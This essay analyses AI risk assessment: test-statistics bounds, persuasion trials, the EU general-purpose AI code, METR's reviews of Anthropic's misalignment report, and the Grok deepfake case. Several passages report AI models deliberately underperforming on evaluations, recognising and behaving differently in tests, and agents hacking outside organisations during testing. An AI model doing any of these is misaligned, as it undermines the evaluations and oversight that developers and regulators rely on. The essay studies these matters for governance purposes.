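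NIST also offers an optional way to group risks by cause, as malfunctions of the model, misuse by humans or harms to society. Privacy appears in all three groups. The profile puts over-reliance and emotional entanglement under misuse by humans, which is odd, because someone who trusts a fluent answer is using a chatbot much as its design encourages. An organisation that adopted this grouping might write rules for users when it ought to change the product.

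NIST's recommendations concentrate on testing before deployment, governance, tracing where content came from, and disclosing incidents. For weapons, NIST suggests monitoring how much AI tools help with planning and which data and tools a system can reach, since access can turn advice into action. It considers monitoring for false statements especially important when an organisation uses a model in consequential decisions. NIST acknowledges that such tests are limited because the science of AI measurement is immature and some risks are unknown and therefore hard to evaluate.

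### What a clean test result proves

Even at the capability layer, where most of the testing happens, a perfect result proves less than it seems to. Say a model fails on a share *p* of all outputs. The chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would still happen 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

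The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out this bound for medicine in 1983, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) builds on it to judge safety tests of AI models.

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a billion outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000,000 |
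| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

A model that passes 10,000 tests without a failure could have no failures in a billion outputs, but it could also have 300,000. A billion outputs is a realistic number, because people send language models billions of queries a day.

Kaur accepts that safety tests have some use. About 300 clean tests are enough to rule out a failure rate of 1%, and a widely used public set of 520 prompts is large enough for common harms, but current test sets are several orders of magnitude too small for rare catastrophic ones. Skilled attackers can do better than a fixed list of prompts. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a team's method draws a harmful answer from a dangerous model 90% of the time and from a safe one 10% of the time. One failed attempt with this method is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts from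 a test for a harm that occurs once in a thousand outputs.

Evaluators can also ask each question many times, because a language model's answers vary at random and a single safe answer may be luck. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. One of Meta's Llama models gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered each one 10,000 times.

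Sampling on that scale takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues developed a method that needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They alter a copy of the model to make harmful answers more likely, sample from the copy, and then correct for the change. If a harmful answer is a hundred times as likely from the altered copy as from the original, it counts as a hundredth of a failure. The method requires access to the model's internal workings, which an outside evaluator of a closed model has only if the developer cooperates.

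### When the tests don't resemble real use

The 3/n bound holds only if the test questions are a fair sample of what people will ask. In the office chatbot example from the start, 0.5% of conversations were about combining medicines, and nobody had listed that use. If the evaluator ran 10,000 clean tests on letters, facts and code, the tests would put no limit at all on failures in the conversations about medicines. The upper bound for real use is then

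0.995 × 0.0003 + 0.005 × 1 ≈ 0.0053

or 5.3 million failures in a billion outputs. That is almost eighteen times the figure in the table, and nearly all of it comes from the untested half a per cent.

Even tests that cover the right topics can give misleading results. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording of a question can change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. The tests must also be independent, because an evaluator learns less from 10,000 prompts that reword the same hundred questions than from 10,000 independent ones. Kaur points out that some models may also recognise a test and behave differently in it.

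A company could reduce the mismatch between its test questions and real use by taking the questions from real conversations, but a new product has none. Logs from an earlier product help only to the extent that people use the new one in the same way. However good the sample is, this kind of test only counts bad outputs, so it can't detect when a series of outputs, each acceptable on its own, harms the person reading them.

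### How far AI can move opinion in one conversation

Persuasion is one such harm, and the EU's code for general-purpose models covers it as harmful manipulation. In June 2026, researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute and several universities published the largest comparison so far of human and AI persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

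In the first three experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The median conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders ranged from random members of the public to champion debaters, most of whom could win large cash prizes.

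| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

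In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and AI increased it by about 21 pence.

The AI systems beat the coached debaters by making more claims, about 37 checkable ones per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI system to the length and speed of a human's messages, it made about 12, and its lead disappeared. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were largely unable to tell which claims were false. A factual accuracy test at the capability layer would therefore have been a poor guide to how persuasive a system was. It also would not have revealed a possible safeguard, limiting the length of replies.

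A regulator could order this kind of trial before release, because it needs only access to the model and paid participants. The trial would measure how much the model can persuade someone who has agreed to listen. This result is most relevant to campaigns and fraudsters who would start the conversation themselves. If a model had little effect even in these favourable conditions, the regulator could worry less about its everyday use. A large effect is harder to interpret, because the trial doesn't measure how often such conversations would happen in ordinary life or how long their effects would last there. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

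### Eight weeks of covert argument

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one with web search, voice and image features, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After giving participants four weeks to get used to it, they randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of these groups had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

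After eight weeks, covert argument had moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point in the intended direction. The open conversation moved it by 21 points. The covert result could easily be chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points. On a more sensitive scale of three questions, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation's effect was 0.36.

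Lack of opportunity explains part of the difference. Velez and colleagues expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter the subject, but after five weeks only a third had. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot for all groups, and exposure rose to 60%. But if the whole effect came from the people exposed, it would still average only about 0.06 standard deviations among them (0.034 ÷ 0.6). A passing remark in a conversation about something else is evidently far less persuasive than a conversation devoted to the subject.

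The contrast between 1 and 21 points still somewhat overstates the difference between covert remarks and open conversation. Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately, before it had time to fade, whereas some of the covert remarks were weeks old. They also chose a subject that few Americans argue about. A chatbot would have more chances to persuade users on a question they raise themselves, such as whom to vote for in the week before an election.

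For regulators, this study addresses a different danger, that a provider might quietly steer its own users. It suggests that one hidden instruction on one policy has little effect over two months, which tests of outputs or single conversations could not have shown. In terms of the risk sum, Hackenburg and colleagues measured the effect of a conversation, and Velez and colleagues showed how much depends on the number of such conversations. Neither experiment reached the systemic layer, because neither measured votes, what participants told their friends, or what happens when opposing campaigns all use the same technology and perhaps cancel each other out.

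### Measuring the upper layers before release

Critics can object that a rule requiring all three layers before release would be impossible to meet, because society can't react to a product it doesn't have. The DeepMind proposal largely concedes this. It says people can anticipate societal harms but can measure them only once a system is in use, and it cites Collingridge's dilemma. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise warns that some problems may appear only in real use, so tests before deployment are inadequate for them.

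The objection is much weaker for the human interaction layer. Both persuasion experiments used models that were already available, but the same designs would work with an unreleased one. The obstacles are cost and time. The experiment by Velez and colleagues took more than three months from the first enrolment to the final survey, and it was still too small to detect a one-point shift reliably. With 2,566 people in the final comparison, the standard error (the typical size of the random error) was 1.36 points. Detecting a true one-point shift four times out of five would take a standard error of about 0.36, and therefore roughly 37,000 people. Trials before release can find large effects on users, but they will often miss small ones that add up across millions of people. They also tend to miss effects that build slowly, such as emotional reliance on a chatbot.

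A staged release comes closer to testing the systemic layer. A provider could offer a model to a few hospitals or one region first, and compare them with similar places that don't have it. Researchers can also use logs from many users to find patterns that would not show up in small studies. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of smartphone data linking heavy use to poorer sleep. But a staged release still exposes the people in the pilot to risk. The results may not apply elsewhere, and some effects change when everyone has the product. If a few job applicants write better letters with a chatbot, they gain an advantage, which disappears once all applicants do the same.

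Simulation exposes nobody to harm, but its results depend on the modeller's assumptions. Labour-market forecasts, for instance, compare the tasks in a job with what AI can do, which isn't enough to tell whether the worker will become more productive or lose the job. In 2023, the DeepMind proposal described AI-simulated participants as too immature to rely on. Even careful preparation can leave assumptions wrong. Before the covert persuasion experiment, Velez and colleagues replayed real conversations to check how often the chatbot would bring up basic income, yet they still greatly overestimated how many people would encounter it. A simulation based on their expectation would have overestimated exposure too.

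A regulator could reasonably require capability tests and a trial with users before any release, because a developer can complete both. For systemic effects, it could approve a limited release, setting in advance a review date and the result that would require the provider to stop. The DeepMind proposal makes developers mainly responsible for testing capability, companies that build applications for evaluating human interaction, and governments and other outside bodies for evaluating systemic impact. This division makes sense given each group's expertise, but the outside bodies would need usage data that only the companies hold. Unless the companies have to share it, the evaluators of systemic impact would have the fewest tests and also know the least about how people use the product.

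## Assessing a model without knowing its uses: the EU code for general-purpose AI

Under the EU's rules for the most advanced general-purpose models, the provider assesses what a model can do and what damage those abilities could cause before customers have chosen any uses. Similarly, a laboratory can measure how easily a fabric burns without knowing whether it will become curtains or pyjamas. The provider no longer needs a complete list of uses, but it does need a list of dangers to test for, and the assessment can still miss harms that aren't on that list.

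### Which models and risks count as systemic

The AI Act's strictest rules for models apply to those with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it, and the Commission can designate others. Training computation is only a rough guide to a model's abilities, but the developer knows the figure before launch.

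The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to these capabilities and can spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

Providers must assess and reduce such risks, but the Act gives little detail on how. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) provides that detail. Independent experts drafted the chapter, and the Commission published it in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. Signing the Code is voluntary, but providers must meet their duties under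 the Act whether or not they sign. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories can use the Code to show that they comply, with less paperwork than under other methods.

### From a dangerous capability to a decision

Every signatory must assess four risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:** the model makes attacks or accidents easier or more destructive.
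- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale.
- **Harmful manipulation:** someone uses the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

Suppose a company has trained a model that is unusually good at biology. The company has to identify biological weapons as a risk because they are on the code's list. It then writes scenarios, and one might describe an attacker with a biology degree but little laboratory experience who uses the model to solve practical problems.

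Next, the company studies the research literature and past incidents, and tests the model. It can run an uplift study, for example, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model. Samwald and colleagues require testers to bring out the model's full abilities, so testers need to match the skills of a realistic attacker and guard against a model that deliberately underperforms. Where appropriate, testers should also get a version with few or no safeguards. Independent evaluators must test the model too, unless it is similar to one already considered safe or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. From this evidence, the company estimates how likely and severe the harm is, in numbers or in words such as "moderate".

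The company compares the results with capability tiers it has defined. A model in the lowest tier might explain textbook biology, and one in the next might help a novice complete a step that novices usually fail. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be beyond what the model can do now. The company also needs a safety margin, because its tests may have missed something or the model may improve later.

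If the risk is too high, the company has to hold the model back or add safeguards, such as filters or access only for vetted users, and then repeat the assessment. It may proceed only once it judges all the systemic risks acceptable. But the Code doesn't define "acceptable". Each company sets and justifies its own limit, so two signatories with identical test results could make different decisions. The provider therefore still makes the most important ethical judgement, as a deployer does under Article 27.

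By the time it releases a model, the company normally sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report explains why the risks are acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would fail. It includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The AI Office gets the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. The company publishes a summary only if this is necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk.

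After release, the company monitors the model through user feedback, public forums, privacy-preserving logs and outside evaluators. The assessment now takes account of actual uses, because a material change in how people use the model is a reason to update the report. For its most capable models, the company normally has to send an update at least every six months.

### Searching for risks beyond the four

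The four listed risks are a minimum. Signatories must also compile a longer list of possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Samwald and colleagues name examples to draw on, including risks to non-discrimination, privacy, public mental health, democratic processes and the environment. Each signatory studies the nature and sources of these possible risks and decides which are systemic risks of its model. It then takes those through the same steps as the risk of biological weapons.

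Suppose the company's model also stereotypes women as less ambitious. When users ask what salary to request, it suggests 2% less on average to those with women's names. If a million women ask about jobs that pay €40,000, follow the advice and get what they request, they lose €800 a year each and €800 million in total. These figures are invented, but such a harm could easily go unnoticed, because a woman who is told to ask for €39,200 has no reason to suspect anything.

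This harm should be on the company's longer list, because non-discrimination is one of the Code's examples and "discriminatory bias" is one of its sources of risk. The company may remove it when studying the nature of the risk, because a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, and much weaker models stereotype people too. The company decides first, and it could plausibly conclude that the risk isn't systemic and stop there. An official could also plausibly reply that people follow salary advice only from a model good enough to earn their trust, so the harm does depend on advanced capabilities.

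Samwald and colleagues also give six characteristics that contribute to a systemic risk. The table applies them to the two examples.

| Characteristic | Biological weapon | Lower salary advice |
|---|---|---|
| Increases with the model's capabilities | Yes | Unclear, since a better model may stereotype less |
| Increases with the model's reach | Somewhat | Yes |
| Can happen quickly | Yes | No, the losses build up over years |
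| Can set off other risks | Yes | Perhaps, for example through lower pensions |
| Is hard or impossible to reverse | Yes | Partly, because later pay often depends on earlier pay |
| Lets a few people or events cause disproportionate damage | Yes | No |

The company can recognise a risk that lacks some of these six characteristics, since they only inform its judgement. But they describe catastrophes much better than they do small losses spread over a million people.

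Even if the harm passes this stage, it could receive a weak acceptance test. Tiers based on capabilities suit stereotyping badly, because it is a tendency of the model that doesn't necessarily grow with its abilities. For risks outside the four, a provider may use "other appropriate" criteria if tiers are unsuitable. These could be a strict limit, such as a difference of no more than 0.5% between men's and women's names, or a promise of "reasonable steps to reduce bias", which would be difficult for anyone to check. The Code requires providers to justify such criteria, but it expressly requires only tiers to be measurable.

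### Why the compulsory list is short

Severity is the best reason to put a few risks first. One successful biological attack could kill thousands of people, and correcting the model afterwards would not help them. A wrong salary suggestion does far less damage, and the provider of a hosted chatbot can correct the model for future users.

Testing also requires qualified staff, who are scarce. Samwald and colleagues expect evaluators to have qualifications such as a doctorate or three years' experience in a relevant field, and they consider at least 20 business days appropriate for testing most systemic risks. A list of thirty compulsory risks could take up the time of the few people who know how to test models for weapons risks, and leave the AI Office with reports that nobody has time to read properly.

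The difficulty of measuring ethical harms is a weaker reason. Some are hard to measure because people disagree about what counts as one, as with the test that treated "Norwegian" and "salmon" as a stereotype. But a company could test the salary advice by asking the same question with men's and women's names. If the suggestions vary by about 10% from one answer to the next, roughly 400 answers for each group would detect a 2% difference four times out of five. It is harder to think of testing salaries in the first place, and then rents, school choices and everything else people ask about. A provider that looks for diffuse harms therefore needs some knowledge of uses, which assessment by capability was supposed to make unnecessary.

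The main objection to the short list is that it leaves other rights to the provider's goodwill. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes fundamental rights alongside safety, but among the Code's four compulsory risks, they appear only under manipulation. A company with no commercial reason to look for discrimination can rule it out early, and then has no duty under the Code to test for it or set a limit. Dignity and culture are not even among the Code's named examples. Dignity is a fundamental right, so a conscientious provider would probably consider it. The gradual loss of a minority language could count as a risk to society as a whole, but someone would first have to identify it as one.

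Assessing other risks is not entirely voluntary, because signatories must search for them and describe the search to the AI Office, which can challenge the result. The Act's use-based rules may also protect a woman when an employer uses software to rank her, but they don't apply when she asks a model for advice. The EU could close part of the gap by adding a short, standard set of discrimination tests that every signatory would run and publish. A test that needs 800 answers would take few specialists away from assessing weapons risks.

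### Who has to own a risk

The Code requires a provider to make someone in the company responsible for each systemic risk it identifies. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets this requirement and adds a checklist. The report distinguishes four responsibilities that a provider must allocate: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance.

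The owner manages the risk and the response to serious incidents. A provider meets the Code's requirement if, among other things, it gives ownership to senior executives who also run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research or the head of product. They can change the model or delay its release, but they have the most to gain from releasing it on time. The Code therefore makes a different executive, such as a chief risk officer, responsible for supporting and monitoring this work. That executive must not run research or product development. A committee of the board oversees the work, and internal auditors check it, with outside help where appropriate.

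This arrangement helps with harms that a company has foreseen but might neglect, because the board knows whom to hold responsible. It doesn't help with the salary advice if the company has already decided that the risk isn't systemic, because the Code then doesn't require any executive to be responsible for it.

### Signatories and enforcement

The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek aren't on the list. Companies that haven't signed must still comply with the Act if they offer their models in the EU, but they have to demonstrate compliance in another way.

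The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for these models since 2 August 2026. The Commission first used the new powers that month, demanding information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

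In October the AI Office sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had hacked outside organisations during testing. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the requests. The companies had already volunteered documents, but the office found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have since changed their risk assessments and safety practices. It has also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

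Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or January 2027, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the replies. OpenAI and Anthropic may have a defence, because the Act exempts research and the incidents happened during tests. But both have signed a Code that covers risks during development, and people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment.

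Cyber offence and loss of control are on the Code's compulsory list, so neither company could easily argue that these risks were unforeseeable. The AI Office has to find out whether the companies did enough about them. For discrimination, which is not on the list, the Office would first have to ask why a provider left the risk out, and it would have no dramatic incident to prompt the question.

The AI Office also has to decide how far to trust what companies tell it. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers point out that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about test results and computing power.

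### How far METR could check Anthropic's judgement

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how difficult such verification is. Anthropic wrote the 186-page report under its own safety policy, but it contains the kind of reasoning that a Model Report needs. In a section on misalignment, which means that a model acts on aims its developer didn't intend, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe and pervasive misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely. It also argues that its safeguards would probably prevent most of the remaining possible catastrophic harm.

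Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content. If a developer can overlook a gap in its own safeguards for that long, an outsider who reads only its report has little chance of finding one.

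METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment section in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their best guess was still that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. That reason weakens as models become more capable, so the next assessment will need better evidence to reach the same conclusion.

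Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report, so they could judge whether its conclusions followed from its evidence but couldn't repeat the tests. Examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

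METR has had better access on other occasions. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers an earlier model, Anthropic supplied an unredacted report and other materials and answered more than two dozen questions. In November, METR published two documents based on extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. That second conclusion would have been much harder to reach from the public report alone.

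However, readers can't check most of the evidence behind these judgements. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, but the public now has to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. The Code gives independent evaluators of released models more freedom, since a provider normally can't delay or block their findings for more than 30 business days.

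Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests. The AI Office will have the same difficulty even when it reads an unredacted Model Report.

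Outsiders could check the salary advice far more easily. A newspaper could ask the public chatbot 800 questions in an afternoon and publish every answer, without the company's permission or any confidential data. But it could do this only after release, when women might already have acted on the advice.

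## Grok's sexualised images and the duty to assess before launch

Biased salary advice could go unnoticed for years, but Grok's sexualised images were hard to miss. In January 2026, users of X were asking Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI had built into the social network, to undress people in ordinary photographs, and Grok was posting the results. Laws in the EU and the UK already required X to assess dangers of this kind, in some cases before launching a new feature. Regulators are still investigating whether it did.

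### What users did and how X responded

Grok needed only a photograph and a short text prompt to generate sexualised images of people. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that it undressed the people pictured, including children, or put them in sexualised positions.

The best-known estimate of the scale comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that studies harm on social media. The group randomly sampled 20,000 of the about 4.6 million images that Grok produced on X between 29 December 2025 and 8 January 2026. It estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in those eleven days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children.

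The figure of 23,000 is 0.5% of 4.6 million, so it rests on about a hundred images in the sample. Random error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from roughly 18,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle therefore overstates the certainty when she writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The legal definition of such material may also be narrower than "sexualised". The group didn't analyse the prompts, so its total of 3 million includes pictures of invented people and of people who may have consented. Even at the lower end of the range, Grok would have produced more than 1,600 sexualised images of children a day.

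X first held its users responsible. In early January, its safety account announced that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploads it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Punishing people who choose a victim and type the request is reasonable, but it happens after the picture exists, and users' responsibility doesn't remove the platform's own legal duties.

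On 9 January X limited Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers. On 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, even for subscribers. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, called X's measures a "welcome development" the next day but continued its investigation, according to the law firm commentary CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*

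The problem outlasted these restrictions. Reuters found that Grok was still generating sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects hadn't consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). In June 2026 WIRED found that Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of well-known women. xAI removed the links that WIRED had reported, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). Hosting old pictures is a failure of moderation and doesn't prove that Grok was still making new ones in June, though the difference probably matters little to the women pictured.

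### The duties that already applied

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms, and its strictest rules apply to those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 34, such a platform must assess the systemic risks of its service every year, including the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence and serious harm to people's physical or mental well-being. It must also assess them before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Article 35 requires it to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it finds. These duties apply whatever the company intends a feature for, so X couldn't avoid them by forbidding a harmful use in its terms.

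The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to assess the risk that users will encounter illegal content, and to reassess it before any significant change to the service. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the assessment duty took effect on 16 March 2025 and the duties to act against illegal content a day later, about nine months before the images appeared. The Act lists intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material as priority illegal content. The law treats a picture made by Grok like any other user's post once someone shares it, according to *Ofcom's Investigations Into AI Platforms*, a commentary by the law firm Katten.

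X's assessors therefore had an easier task than the benefits office with its chatbot. Before X let people edit photographs with Grok, an assessor could have checked whether the new tool made either of two offences on the British list easier to commit. A few adult staff could have volunteered their own photographs for a test. If Grok had undressed them in the edited pictures, X could have held the tool back until it refused such requests.

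EU data-protection law may have required a third assessment of the same feature. Ireland's Data Protection Commission is investigating whether X met several duties, including carrying out a data-protection impact assessment, according to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*.

### What X is known to have assessed

X has produced three annual risk reports under the DSA, and Vergnolle found that none of them mentions Grok. Timing may excuse the first report, which was due in August 2023, before xAI released Grok that November, but it doesn't excuse the later ones. X might argue that Grok is at least partly a separate product, since it comes in three variants. Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between Grok and X and concluded that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, and that X should have assessed it either way.

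If Vergnolle is right, X left Grok out of its published assessments altogether, whereas the evaluator in the medicines example missed only one use of a chatbot. Better predictions of what users will type could not fix an omission of that kind.

The reports did consider child sexual abuse material. In one of them, X calls it a "highly adversarial area" but rates its spread as a "low risk item" because it judged that its controls were managing the risk. Such a rating needs revision when a platform adds an image generator. One common control compares uploads with a database of known abuse images, which is of little use against a picture Grok has just made. Vergnolle also found that X's reports treat the protection of minors mostly as a matter of checking ages and limiting minors' access to the platform. Those measures do not protect a child who has never used X but whose photograph somebody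 else uploads.

X may still have made an assessment that it didn't publish. PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks* reports that the Commission is examining whether X carried out a separate assessment of Grok's functions and submitted it before deploying them. If X did, the case depends on whether the assessment was adequate and what X did in response.

### Where the investigations stand

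Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and gave it until 9 January to respond (Mann, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*, 2026). Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Among other things, it is examining whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes (SCL, *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*, 2026).

In October Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content, setting aside the duties specific to children for now without making any finding on them. It did so because X had corrected a fault Ofcom found, which let some accounts without a verified age reach pornography on the site. That fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok. As of early December, Ofcom doesn't appear to have issued a provisional decision, though it plans another update before the end of the year.

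The British case covers X but not xAI, because the Act limits what Ofcom can do about images that people create with standalone chatbots, according to MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026). Ofcom can therefore examine how X handled the risk of an image spreading on the network, but it has less power over xAI, which trained the model that made the image.

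The Commission opened its own case on 26 January to examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to the platform (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission hasn't reached a decision.

The Commission's case against Meta suggests how long the Grok case might take. On 3 December 2026 the Commission published preliminary findings that Meta had failed to adequately assess the risk of scam advertisements, including its severity and probability. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta had identified this risk, but the risk remained largely unchanged over the company's first four annual reports. The Commission had opened the case about 31 months earlier, in April 2024. At the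 same speed, X would receive preliminary findings in August 2028. The Grok case could well go faster, since nobody disputes that the pictures existed.

### Whether the harm was foreseeable

Nobody can list everything people will ask of an open-ended system, but several public documents had already identified this particular harm. NIST's 2024 guidance on generative AI includes synthetic child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. The same year, the EU adopted a directive that gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise the publication of certain sexually explicit deepfakes. The British duties came into force in March 2025. Grok's video generator already had a "spicy" mode, which should have made its developers think about whom users would put in such videos.

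The earlier lists are the better evidence that X ignored warnings, because it had months or years to act on them. Privacy International also attributes the scandal to ignored warnings, but the example it gives a date for is a set of measures on deepfakes that Italy's data-protection authority adopted in December 2025. X could hardly have planned a launch that same month around those measures.

They were also specific enough for someone to choose a safeguard. A company that expects users to ask Grok to undress real people can block such edits. X announced this block in mid-January, about two weeks after the start of the period that the Center for Countering Digital Hate studied. It could probably have introduced the block in December, although Reuters later found that it didn't work reliably.

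X didn't need an accurate forecast to decide whether to launch the tool. Its best defence is that the scale was hard to predict, because a trend can spread through a social network in hours and an assessor in early December couldn't have known that users would make millions of sexualised images. But if the assessor had expected only a tenth of the estimated share of sexualised images of children, 0.05% of 4.6 million images would still have been 2,300 in eleven days. For a harm this severe, that forecast would have been reason enough to delay the tool.

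The evidence that X failed to foresee the harm is therefore weak. There is stronger evidence that it failed to assess the risk, though the Commission may find an unpublished assessment, and the strongest evidence is that it failed to act. According to internal documents that Vergnolle cites, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. An outside estimate puts Grok's users at 83.5 million a month by the end of that year. Vergnolle concludes that Grok's makers deliberately removed safeguards or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. No regulator has yet confirmed her judgement about their motives.

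Regulators may have missed a chance too. The Commission had been investigating X under the DSA since December 2023, and an official reading the annual reports could have noticed that they didn't cover a chatbot millions of people were using on the platform. The EU code for general-purpose models would have been little help, because such images don't fall under any of its four compulsory risks.

### The ban and its exception for safeguards

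The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which postponed the high-risk duties, also amended Article 5 of the AI Act to ban systems that generate or alter realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexually explicit activity without that person's explicit consent. The ban also covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms that it has applied since 2 December 2026.

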